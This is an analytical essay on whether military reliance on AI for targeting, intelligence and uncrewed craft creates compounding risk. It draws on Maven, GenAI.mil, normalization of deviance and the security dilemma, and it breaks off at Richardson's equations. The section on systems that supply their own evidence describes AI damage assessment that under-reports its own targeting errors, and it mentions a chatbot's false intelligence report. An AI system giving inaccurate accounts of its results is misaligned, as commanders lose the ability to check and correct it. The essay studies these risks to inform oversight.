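# Does military AI make risk compound? Feedback loops between reliance on AI and riskier missions

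## What it means for risk to compound

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, write intelligence reports, draft plans and steer uncrewed craft. One fear is that this reliance reinforces itself. A military gets through a risky operation with the help of AI and then approves a slightly riskier one, and each success makes the next increase in risk easier to approve. Risk would then compound, as interest does on a debt. But accepted risk could also rise once, when a military adopts the tools, and stay there. Or it could fall, since better information and fewer soldiers in danger should make operations safer.

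Most of the public detail comes from the United States. Lyngaas (2026) reports in the CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces have used AI more in the war with Iran than in any previous conflict.

### Three uses of AI, and where a person decides

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, assessments or plans, leaving the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks that governments and companies have proposed for such systems. Some tasks help people understand the situation, such as mapping enemy forces or spotting unusual ship movements. Others are part of planning, such as choosing artillery targets, pairing weapons with them or drafting courses of action. The most ambitious are predicting political instability or who will win a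 battle. Physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or coordinating a swarm of drones, falls outside the definition because no person uses the output to make a decision.

The reliability of the answers varies a good deal across that list. Software can use well-understood physics to forecast where a ballistic missile will land, but it has no such basis for forecasting what an enemy commander will do. Probasco and colleagues argue that some uncertainty about the commander's actions will remain however good the software becomes.

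The plainest example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, which draws on Palantir's own demonstrations, the software puts yellow boxes around potential targets, outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and recommends a weapon for each target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a video how it moves a potential target into a queue for military leaders to consider. Staff used to do that work by hand, across eight or nine separate systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that humans make the decisions and that AI makes no lethal ones. Commanders are legally responsible for those decisions, though Lyngaas notes that the law sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

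A person makes the decision, but may do so with little scrutiny. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. His case illustrates what researchers call automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, but one soldier's story doesn't show how common the habit is.

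In uncrewed systems, which are vehicles steered by software or a remote pilot, people have been making their decisions earlier. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces this change through bombs. In the Vietnam War, an operator marked the target with a laser; by the late 1990s, the operator only had to enter coordinates. Target-recognition software now in development lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack. A loitering weapon of this kind circles, searches on its own and destroys itself in a single strike. The operator has chosen the type of target and the area, but may never have seen the particular vehicle the weapon hits.

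Handing work to a machine does not by itself add risk. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. She sees the danger in how people and machines work together, and thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security.

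General chatbots are the most widespread and least warlike of the three uses. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered staff a version of Google's Gemini and has since added Grok and ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version is meant for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a typical use: Army recruiters can ask a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs. If a recruiter acts on a wrong answer, the worst likely result is a botched application. The stakes are higher when staff use a chatbot for intelligence work. In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had drawn from a chatbot, according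 to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

### Mission risk and accepted risk

Mission risk is the expected harm from an operation, with the severity of each possible outcome weighted by its likelihood. It has three parts: losses to one's own force, harm to civilians, and the chance of a wider conflict. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. If a navy sends a drone instead of a crewed aircraft to watch a rival's coast, it risks no aircrew, but the flight can still provoke the rival, who may feel freer to shoot at a drone. Anyone who claims that AI makes operations "safer" or "riskier" therefore has to specify which part they mean.

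Accepted risk is the highest mission risk that a commander or government will approve at a given time. It can stay the same while missions change a great deal. Suppose a commander approves raids with up to two expected casualties and rejects one with four. If better reconnaissance halves the expected casualties, the commander will approve a raid the force would not have tried before, but accepted risk is still two. It rises only when the commander begins to approve raids with three expected casualties. Much of the argument about military AI confuses bolder missions with higher accepted risk, and evidence of bolder missions is much easier to find.

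### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists call a rise in intensity, such as a fiercer bombardment, vertical escalation. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, adds horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to new places or domains.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a combatant intends it, to gain an advantage or send the enemy a signal. It is inadvertent when a combatant acts on purpose but does not realise that the enemy will see the act as crossing a line. This happens even to competent people, because such lines are subjective and sometimes shift during a war. Escalation is accidental when the act itself was a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a border.

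The distinction matters because each mechanism has its own remedy. Deterrence addresses deliberate escalation. Reducing inadvertent escalation requires learning the other side's red lines and stating one's own. Training, discipline and clear rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, help prevent accidental escalation. An AI system that misidentifies a truck could lead to accidental escalation. One that correctly finds a command post, which the enemy happens to regard as part of its nuclear forces, could lead to inadvertent escalation, and greater accuracy would not prevent it.

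According to the RAND study, people cause escalation and weapons are their means of doing it. The study adds that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality will also let it cross thresholds faster. HCSS holds that escalation easily reinforces itself whatever set it off, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself. An analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies grants that incidents can escalate a crisis, but finds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The HCSS and MIT claims are compatible, because a crisis can escalate through several stages by its own momentum and still leave leaders to decide whether to go to war.

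### Accumulation: more missions at the same risk

Total risk can grow without any change in behaviour if the number of missions increases while the risk of each stays the same. This is called accumulation. Suppose each mission independently carries a 0.1% chance of a serious incident. The chance of completing *n* missions without an incident is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one incident is about 9.5% over 100 missions and about 63% over 1,000.

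AI makes it easy for risk to accumulate, because it removes the labour that used to limit the pace. According to Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models (the technology behind chatbots), and 5,000 a day afterwards. If one in every thousand targets were misidentified, a rate invented here for illustration, the expected number of errors would rise from one a day to five with no loosening of standards. The real effect depends on how many processed targets commanders go on to attack and how well staff check them first.

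The number of people using AI has grown faster still. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put GenAI.mil at 1.5 million users in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* (Siegel) cites him for a rise of 1,775%, which implies a start near 80,000. By the beginning of September, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Later that month, Graham's headline reported more than 2 million users in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). These numbers show how quickly reliance can spread, but we can infer very little about mission risk from them, since most of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

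Because risk accumulates across missions, a count of incidents alone can't show whether a force ran more missions or accepted more risk on each one. Suppose a force starts with 100 missions, each with a 0.1% chance of an incident. Doubling either the number of missions or the risk per mission raises the chance of at least one incident to about 18%. To show that accepted risk has risen, one needs to know how many missions there were and what risk commanders knowingly approved for each.

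Accumulated risk can still be serious, and it can grow even when each mission becomes safer. If AI halved the chance of an incident per mission from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the force then flew 1,000 missions instead of 100, the chance of at least one incident would rise from 9.5% to about 39%. Flying fewer missions or making fewer errors per mission would reduce this risk. Compounding risk needs a different remedy because it comes from the link between one decision and the next.

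### Compounding: a rise that causes further rises

Compounding means that a rise in accepted risk in one round causes a further rise in the next. In each round, a military approves operations, sees how they turn out and sets its limits again. Army Cyber Command follows a roughly similar cycle with its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began using agents in a handful of cyber roles in April and has since mapped out agents for a whole Cyber Protection Team. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said staff monitor the agents daily and weekly, retrain them where needed and give them more autonomy as they perform well.

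That isn't compounding. If the agents really are getting better, the command can give them more to do at the same risk, and Eubank said that a human still checks all of their work. Risk would compound if each month without an incident led the command to tolerate a higher chance of harm.

The word "causes" also excludes cases where reliance on AI and accepted risk rise together because something else drives both. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that organisations may over-rely on decision support in extreme situations, when their tolerance for risk is high. In a desperate war, then, the emergency could increase both reliance on AI and accepted risk. On a chart, this would look like feedback, although neither increase caused the other.

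The simplest model of the process takes one line:

r(next) = a + b × r(now)

Here r is accepted risk, in arbitrary units. The term a is the risk that arises afresh in each round from the stakes of the war, the rules in force and the quality of the tools. The feedback strength, b, is the share of one round's accepted risk that carries over to the next. In these examples, a is 1 and r starts at 1. If b is zero, accepted risk stays at 1 in every round. The table shows accepted risk by round for that case and three others.

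| Feedback strength (b) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 6.9 | 8.9 | settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 18.5 | 64 | no limit |

When b is below 1, each increase in accepted risk is smaller than the one before, and accepted risk approaches a / (1 − b). With a at 1 and b at 0.9, that limit is 10, since the round after 10 is 1 + 9, which is 10 again. When b is above 1, each increase is larger than the last, and accepted risk never levels off. When b is exactly 1, accepted risk rises by the same amount every round, reaching 11 after ten rounds and 21 after twenty.

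After two rounds, the path that will level off at 10 has reached 2.71, and the path that will never level off has reached 3.31. Real data are patchy and noisy, so nobody could use them to tell these paths apart this early. The steps shrink on the first path and grow on the second, but seeing that takes more comparable rounds than most wars have yet had.

Feedback also magnifies any change in a. If AI adds 0.2 to a, accepted risk ends up 0.2 higher when b is zero, 0.4 higher when b is 0.5, and 2 higher when b is 0.9. If AI instead takes 0.2 off a, because commanders who see more clearly become choosier, accepted risk ends up 2 lower when b is 0.9. Strong feedback therefore doesn't show that AI makes war riskier unless we also know that AI's initial effect is to raise a.

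The model is an illustration. Nobody has measured b for any military, and it may not be constant, since a disaster, a new rule or a new commander could change it suddenly. The model also combines the three parts of mission risk into a single number, r, which can hide one part rising while another falls. Risk can't grow forever, because a force will eventually run out of targets, money or political support, so "runaway" can only describe a limited period. The model also has only one actor, and showing how rivals respond to each other would take a version with two states.

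Even so, it distinguishes four possible outcomes. If AI lowers a, accepted risk falls. If AI raises a, accepted risk rises, and b determines how. The rise is one-off if b is close to zero, amplified but eventually level if b is clearly above zero but below 1, and runaway if b is above 1. Only the last two count as compounding. Accumulation can occur with any of the four, even when accepted risk falls.

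### The positions and the questions that divide them

Some argue that a military drifts toward greater risk even without outside pressure, because AI makes risky missions look cheap or safe and each success makes the last departure from caution seem normal. Others attribute the drift to rivalry, with each state loosening its limits because it fears the other will. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Still others doubt that risk compounds, either because they expect AI to restrain force through better information and greater precision, or because they expect risk to rise only once.

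These positions differ on four questions, each about a different part of the model. The first is whether people accept riskier choices when an AI recommends them. If they don't, feedback has little to amplify. The second is whether AI models playing out a crisis in a wargame escalate turn after turn, or escalate sharply once and then hold. The third is whether accepted risk has risen in the campaigns themselves, after adjusting for the growth in the number of missions. The fourth is whether errors lead militaries to pull back, which would weaken the feedback. CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, say US forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

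## The case that one military using AI drifts towards riskier missions

A military could drift towards riskier missions even without pressure from a rival. Four changes inside the organisation might cause this. Losses become easier to accept, a run of successes makes old limits look too strict, AI systems begin to supply the evidence for their own reliability, and the force loses the people who could work without those systems. Each change can raise the risk that commanders accept, but not all of them make that risk compound.

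### Cheaper losses

Suppose a commander approves a mission when its benefit exceeds the expected losses to the force plus the expected harm from escalation. (Harm to civilians also matters, but this example omits it for simplicity.) A reconnaissance flight near a rival's coast has a benefit of 10, measured on the same scale as the losses and harm. With a crew aboard, expected losses are 8, so the commander will approve the flight only if the expected harm from escalation is below 2. With a drone, expected losses fall to 0.4, so the commander will approve the flight if the expected harm from escalation is below 9.6.

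The limit on total expected harm is 10 in both cases, but escalation could account for at most a fifth of that total before and can account for almost all of it afterwards. A government worried about a wider war would see the escalation risk that the commander accepts rise nearly fivefold, even though the commander is applying the same rule.

This rise happens only once. After the switch to drones, expected losses can fall by at most another 0.4, so even a free drone would add little to the 7.6 already gained. A force that replaces the crews of its patrol aircraft one year and of its minesweepers a few years later will see a rise each time, but each is caused by the new machines, not by the previous rise. In the previous section's model, making each loss less serious raises *a* but does not change *b*, the feedback strength.

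Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, describes a second effect. Many naval officers assume that uncrewed ships calm a crisis, because nobody dies when the other side destroys one. A navy that believes this may send such ships closer to an adversary's territory or defences, and the adversary may conclude that an attack is coming. Panter calls this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone or something else bears the consequences. In the example, the commander's estimate of the harm from escalation would fall along with the expected losses. If the commander puts that harm at 5 when it is really 12, the flight goes ahead even though its expected harm exceeds its benefit.

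In Panter's most serious case, a navy might scatter small underwater craft that carry only sonar, thinking them harmless because they have neither crews nor missiles. But the craft could find an adversary's nuclear-armed submarines, which deter an attack only as long as they stay hidden. An adversary that expected to lose those submarines might feel pressure to fire their missiles first. Panter raises this as a question for planners. When he wrote in 2023, no navy had used uncrewed vessels widely enough to settle the matter, and in his words "everything remains a projection".

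CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a study by an American research organisation, reaches a similar view from a review of uncrewed operations at sea. It finds that removing the crew changes how much a force values a craft, and therefore how much risk it will take with it. Deliberate escalation becomes more tempting because it endangers none of the force's own people, and inadvertent escalation also becomes more likely because states haven't agreed on what uncrewed craft may do. In 2016, for instance, China seized an American underwater drone as a "hazard to navigation", while the United States insisted it had the immunity of a sovereign vessel. CNA also warns that superiors may supervise drone operators less closely when no lives are at stake.

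But CNA also lists effects in the other direction. A force may wait longer before firing in defense of a drone, and after losing one it has no crew to rescue and less reason to retaliate.

A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, calls the CNA analysis largely conceptual and offers three drone incidents, from 2018, 2019 and 2023, as real cases. In the two later incidents, however, the side attacking the drone took the bold step. The drone's owner took the extra risk only in 2018, when an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace. Even then, the paper infers the motive from the strength of Israel's air defences, which would have made the same flight reckless in a crewed aircraft.

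Some newer aircraft have this trade-off built into their design. The US Air Force and the company Anduril are developing Fury, a drone that flies ahead of piloted fighters. It is attritable, or cheap enough for a commander to accept losing it. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, says such drones are meant to fly into dangers that pilots must avoid, set off enemy radars and draw missile fire. Khachatryan expects this to help civilians, since a pilot who isn't dodging missiles has more time to verify a target and call off a doubtful strike. He adds that the law would then demand more care from the pilot. The drone could therefore reduce harm to civilians, but it could also make it easier to approve flights into defended airspace, which risk escalation.

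Mission records could refute the argument that commanders accept more risk when they have less to lose. If commanders sent drones along the same routes as the crewed aircraft they replaced, and no closer to a rival's defences, then having less to lose would not be changing the risks they accept.

### Success as precedent

A long run of success can also lead a commander to relax limits on risk, and this can happen repeatedly. The best-documented example comes from NASA. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 and finds the same pattern behind both, which she calls normalization of deviance. A departure from safe practice comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

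Challenger's weak point was its O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how engineers tried to fix this weakness with heat-resistant putty. Shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the flaw as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

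Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for its decisions and followed it. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Sometimes a flight had less damage than the one before, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some problems seemed too odd to happen again, while others happened so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each decision that ended well set a precedent for the next, and newcomers who objected learned that this was how the organisation did things.

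The same sequence could happen with an AI system that recommends targets. Suppose the rules require two independent sources before a strike. On a busy night, a unit accepts one source plus the system's recommendation, and nothing goes wrong. This becomes the unit's habit, and some weeks later an officer approves a strike on the recommendation alone. The officer compares the request with last month's practice, which already fell short of the written rule.

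When the standard moves in this way, risk compounds. Suppose an officer approves any mission up to 10% riskier than the last one that ended well, and the first mission has a 1% chance of disaster. If every request is for the full 10% increase, the twentieth mission has about a 6% chance of disaster. But there is a 56% chance that all twenty will end well, in which case the officer will have seen no reason to stop. This is the runaway case from the previous section, with *b* at 1.1 and nothing new added in each round. An officer who compared every request with the original limit would have allowed no further increase after the first.

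*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes a similar process of "fine-tuning". Past successes change people's beliefs about the odds, and engineers and managers keep adjusting the system in pursuit of partly conflicting goals. These adjustments lower the chance of success until something serious fails. *Lessons Learned and Murphy's Corollary* (Meier, 2015) traces the problem to caution. Test pilots fly only when they are very confident of a good result, so almost every flight ends well, and each good result seems to confirm that the decision to fly was right.

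The military counterpart is "practical drift", a term that Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, uses for the way people slowly move away from written procedure. He developed the idea to explain how US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The original order for the no-fly zone contained detailed rules for coordinating air traffic, including safeguards against firing on friendly aircraft. According to the U.S. Army's *Practical drift and logistics policy*, units rotated in and out of the area and made dozens of local adjustments, until the rules no longer worked as intended.

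Practical drift can happen without anyone accepting more risk. Each unit can make a change that is sensible for its own purposes without knowing how it fits with other units' changes. Risk then keeps rising, but one change does not necessarily cause the next, so Snook's case is stronger evidence for repeated drift than for compounding. It does show that an armed force with written rules and professional staff can lose its safeguards without deciding to.

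Outside pressure complicates the shuttle case as well. NASA depended on Congress for its budget and had to meet a launch schedule to keep its political support. Vaughan treats these demands as part of the cause. Some of the rise in risk may therefore have come from new pressure in each round, which belongs in *a*, and some from precedent, which belongs in *b*. A military at war faces similar pressure. A former senior official who worked on AI in combat says in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that commanders typically work through their initial target list in about two weeks and then demand more targets.

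### What a clean record is worth

Relaxing after a run of successes isn't always a mistake, because success is evidence that a system works. The difficulty is knowing how much evidence it provides. Suppose a commander expects 1% of missions to fail, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it rested on a record of one failure in 100 missions. Statisticians write such a belief as a Beta(1, 99) distribution. The commander's estimate after further missions is then:

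estimated failure rate = (1 + failures) / (100 + missions)

After 100 clean missions, the estimate is 1/200, or 0.5%. A commander who holds the expected loss fixed will therefore accept missions that would do twice as much harm if they failed. But if the true failure rate has been 1% all along, 100 clean missions in a row will happen by chance about 37% of the time. In that case, the commander takes on twice the expected loss while believing it is unchanged.

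| Clean missions so far | Estimated failure rate | Stakes the commander accepts | Chance of this run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.33% | 3 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.25% | 4 | 5% |

The stakes rise again with each hundred clean missions, but they don't compound, because each rise comes from the new missions. The commander would reach the same estimate if the stakes had stayed at 1 throughout. The calculation also lowers the stakes after a failure. If mission 101 fails, the estimate becomes 2/201, which is almost exactly 1%, and the accepted stakes fall back to where they began. An officer who judges each request by the last success has no such check, because the comparison no longer includes the original limit.

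The calculation also assumes that every mission is equally good evidence about the next. A targeting system's success against tanks in open desert is weak evidence of how it will do against vans in a city. If the commander relies on the record from easier missions to approve a harder one, the estimate of the risk will be too low even if that record owed nothing to luck.

The shuttle's record was much shorter, with 24 launches without a loss before Challenger's final flight. Before the disaster, engineers put the chance of failure at 1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. At that rate, there is a 79% chance of 24 launches without a loss, and by the formula above, such a run should have lowered the estimate only to about 0.8%. Yet Vaughan reports that it strengthened NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was "operational" rather than experimental.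 The presidential commission on the accident concluded that NASA had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

### Do organisations learn from near misses?

Organisations can learn before a disaster happens, because a close call sometimes frightens people into taking more care. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But drift affected how it handled ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to withstand.

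Experiments on near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not, help to explain the difference. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes, and so feel safer after them. In their account, this feeling is separate from the calculated risk, so a manager can know the statistics and still feel safer than the statistics warrant.

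*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) finds that whether a near miss leads to complacency or action depends on how people interpret it. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. The paper's examples include hurricanes and a storm that threatens an oil rig.

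Suppose that five of the 100 clean missions were near misses, each with a one-in-five chance of disaster, so that on average they would have produced one disaster. A commander who counts all five as successes estimates the risk at 0.5% and doubles the stakes, while one who counts them together as one failure estimates it at 2/200, or 1%, and has no reason to raise them.

Whether a military that uses AI becomes more careful after a close call therefore depends largely on how it records the event. Staff might discover at the last moment that a chatbot's report was false, as happened in 2026 when US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship. They could record this as evidence that the checks work or as evidence that the next false report might get through. Both readings fit the facts, but only the second would make staff more careful.

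Even when an organization learns from an accident, the lesson can fade. After Challenger, NASA began recording every anomaly to track problems over time, and it let engineers take part in the entire pre-launch review. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff and shifted more of their work to contractors. Vaughan found that successful missions made these cuts look justified, since a reliable shuttle seemed to need less checking. Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it.

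The shuttle is a persuasive example partly because it ended in two disasters. Organisations that stay careful through a long clean record are rarely the subject of famous books, so we can't learn from case studies alone how often success leads to drift. Vaughan cautions that in hindsight we don't see the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented. The most useful evidence against normalization would be a force that kept its original limits through a long quiet period, or tightened them after close calls and kept them tight. The argument would not apply to a force in which the risk that commanders approved was unrelated to how long they had gone without a failure.

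### Systems that supply their own evidence

Normalization depends on people misreading a record, but an AI system can also make the record itself misleading. *Losing the Loop*, by Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University, describes how this might happen. A force uses an AI system to choose what to strike, then uses the same data systems to judge what the strike achieved. Commanders infer the result from data that share the blind spots of the original recommendation, instead of observing it directly. Annett and Giordano warn that without continuous checking against the real world, risk "can compound rapidly and systemically".

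Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 100 of them. An independent team would find most of these errors. The system's own damage assessment finds only 20, because the same flaw that made it classify a farm lorry as a rocket launcher before the strike makes it classify the wreck as a destroyed launcher afterwards. The commander is therefore shown an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%.

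That misjudgement would raise accepted risk only once. If the system hides four errors out of five every month, the commander's estimate is too low by the same factor every month. The underestimate grows only if past results shape future recommendations. If the force adds the farm lorry to its library of confirmed rocket launchers, for example, the system will rate similar lorries as more likely targets. If every two hidden errors lead on average to one more, the original 80 will eventually become 160. If each leads on average to more than one, the number will keep growing until someone checks from outside.

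Even when mistakes increase in this way, a commander accepts more risk only if the apparent success persuades them to approve strikes in more crowded places, say, or with less review. The loop therefore requires a change in both the software and the judgment of the person reading its results. Annett and Giordano argue that both changes are likely, since people question a tool less as it becomes faster and more consistent, but they offer no measurements of either.

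A force might neglect the checks because they take time, and saving time is the main attraction of the tool. If it fully verified every result, it would lose part of the speed it had gained. The temptation to skip the checks is greatest when operations move fastest.

Uncrewed ships have a mechanical version of this problem. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, point out that the computers monitoring such a ship's engines and cooling system need electricity from those engines and cooling from that system. A power fault can disable the equipment meant to report it. On a crewed ship, a sailor might hear an odd noise or notice water in the fuel while every reading was still within limits.

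Independent inspection could test the argument about targeting. Investigators could visit a random sample of strike sites, or examine images that the system had not used, and compare the error rate they find with the system's own figure. If the two rates kept matching as the force used the system more, the evidence would not be circular. A growing gap would support Annett and Giordano, but it would not show whether commanders had responded by taking more risk.

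### Losing the means to go back

Reliance on an AI system can leave a force unable to stop using it, even if the force finds it unreliable, because the people and skills that the older method required are gone. Suppose 50 analysts each check ten targets a day, for a total of 500. With AI, ten analysts can handle the same 500, so the force moves the other 40 to different work. If the system proves unreliable a year later, the remaining ten can properly check only 100 targets a day without it. The commander must then give up four-fifths of the strikes, spend a fifth of the usual time on each target, or keep using a system with known faults.

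The analysts who remain may also lose their skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders learn to make sense of confused situations through practice, and that deferring to AI deprives them of that practice. Officers who have always had AI have less experience to compare its advice with than commanders who learned the job before it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that military academies train officers to challenge AI recommendations, and that headquarters keep a way of working without AI.

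In March 2026, Washington Technology found little sign that the Pentagon was taking such steps, or even monitoring how AI affected its users. A former senior official suggested that the speed of deployment might be the reason. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was concerned about a different kind of dependence, in which military users come to rely on a single tool that they can't trust. He was referring to products from the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk. Military planners were still using them, including in the Middle East, while the Pentagon worked on replacements. This continued use alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because replacing any software takes time, and the Pentagon was looking for another AI supplier rather than planning to work without one.

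Panter and Falcone describe a more lasting form of lock-in at sea, which they call "perhaps the most dangerous feedback loop of all". Under the US Navy's plans in 2022, uncrewed vessels would take over much of the work of finding mines, submarines and enemy ships. Because these vessels are likely to break down sooner than crewed ones, crewed ships would need spare capacity to step in. Yet the Navy also planned to use uncrewed vessels to maintain the size of its fleet as it retired older crewed ships.

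They also explain how it could lead commanders to accept more risk. If the uncrewed vessels that find targets fail before the ships that carry missiles, commanders will still be able to shoot but will see less and less. They may then fire early, at poorer targets, or send crewed ships into greater danger to carry out the same missions.

This kind of reliance reinforces itself, because a force that practises less without AI gets worse at operating without it and so has stronger reasons to use AI next time. But a force can depend completely on AI and still use it only for cautious missions. Dependence mainly keeps the risk a force accepts from falling after something else has raised it.

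Regular exercises without the AI tools would show whether lock-in is real. If staff could switch off the AI for a week and still plan operations as well and as quickly as their predecessors did, the force would still be able to do without it. The same would be true if the force withdrew a faulty system in the middle of a campaign without lowering its standards for approving strikes.

### How one change can strengthen another

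Replacing crews with drones makes losses less serious. This raises accepted risk only once, but it can also speed up the drift that comes from success. A force that flies ten crewed missions a month takes ten months to fly 100. If drones let it fly 100 a month, a commander who relaxes after every 100 clean missions will relax ten times as often. The pace at which accepted risk rises then depends on the growth in missions, which is accumulation and not compounding.

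Drones can also make a military's record look better than it is. When a crew dies, the military holds an inquiry, which may uncover a bad map or a careless approval. But it expects to lose some attritable drones, so it may not investigate when one is lost, even if the same bad map was the cause. An automated assessment could then record the mission as a success, and if headquarters had cut its staff, fewer people there could question the result.

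In the commander's calculation, a single failure returned the accepted stakes to their starting level. This happens only if the commander counts the loss as a failure. If the commander treats a lost drone as routine, the estimated chance of failure keeps falling and the accepted stakes keep rising until the force loses something it can't treat as routine.

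## The case that rivals push each other towards riskier use of AI

A military that doesn't loosen its limits on AI after a long run of successes may still loosen them in response to a rival. Suppose one state requires an officer to approve every shot by its air defences, while its neighbour lets software fire at drones without approval. The first state's officers fear that a few seconds' delay would lose them any exchange of fire, so they drop the requirement. The neighbour notices and lets its own software fire at crewed aircraft as well. Both states have helped make their border more dangerous, though neither wanted to. Reforms inside one military can't fully stop a loop like this, because it also depends on what the other military does.

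### The security dilemma and the spiral model

Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, but those steps make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind. This can happen even when both states want peace, because no higher authority can enforce their promises and most weapons that can defend a border can also be used to attack across it.

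In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis added an account of how leaders think, called the spiral model. Leaders know that their own preparations are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too, so when the rival arms in reply, they see hostility where there may be only fear. They arm further, and the rival draws the same conclusion about them. Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and restraint invites an attack. Reassurance helps if the rival is afraid but does harm if it is aggressive, and leaders often can't tell which is true.

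Jervis later argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when the weapons for each look alike. Military AI fits the second condition well, because the same target-recognition software can serve a defensive battery or a surprise attack. Rivals can count tanks by satellite, but they can't see how much authority an officer has given to a program, and changing a setting can change that authority.

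It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured assaults ruinous for the attacker. If that pattern holds elsewhere, states have less reason to fear a sudden attack or to react to each other's preparations.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, described arms races with a pair of equations. His *x* and *y* were the armaments of two sides. Here they stand for the risk that each side accepts in delegating decisions to AI:

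dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

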